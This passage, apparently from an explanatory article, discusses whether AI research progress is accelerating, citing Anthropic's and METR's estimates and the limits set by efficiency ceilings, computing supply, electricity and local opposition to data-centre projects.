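The overall pace of progress is a more direct test, and Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its own pace. METR estimated a single year of doubled progress there, which could be the start of a lasting acceleration or a temporary spurt. Cunningham and colleagues explain how a spurt could end. A program running at half its maximum efficiency can double its speed only once, and after that the company has to find improvements elsewhere.

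A shortage of computing power could end a spurt too, since the supply depends on electricity, investors and local politics. In the first three months of 2026, opposition from residents led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects. Faster thinking could help design better chips and cheaper power stations, but somebody still has to build them, and local residents may oppose the construction.
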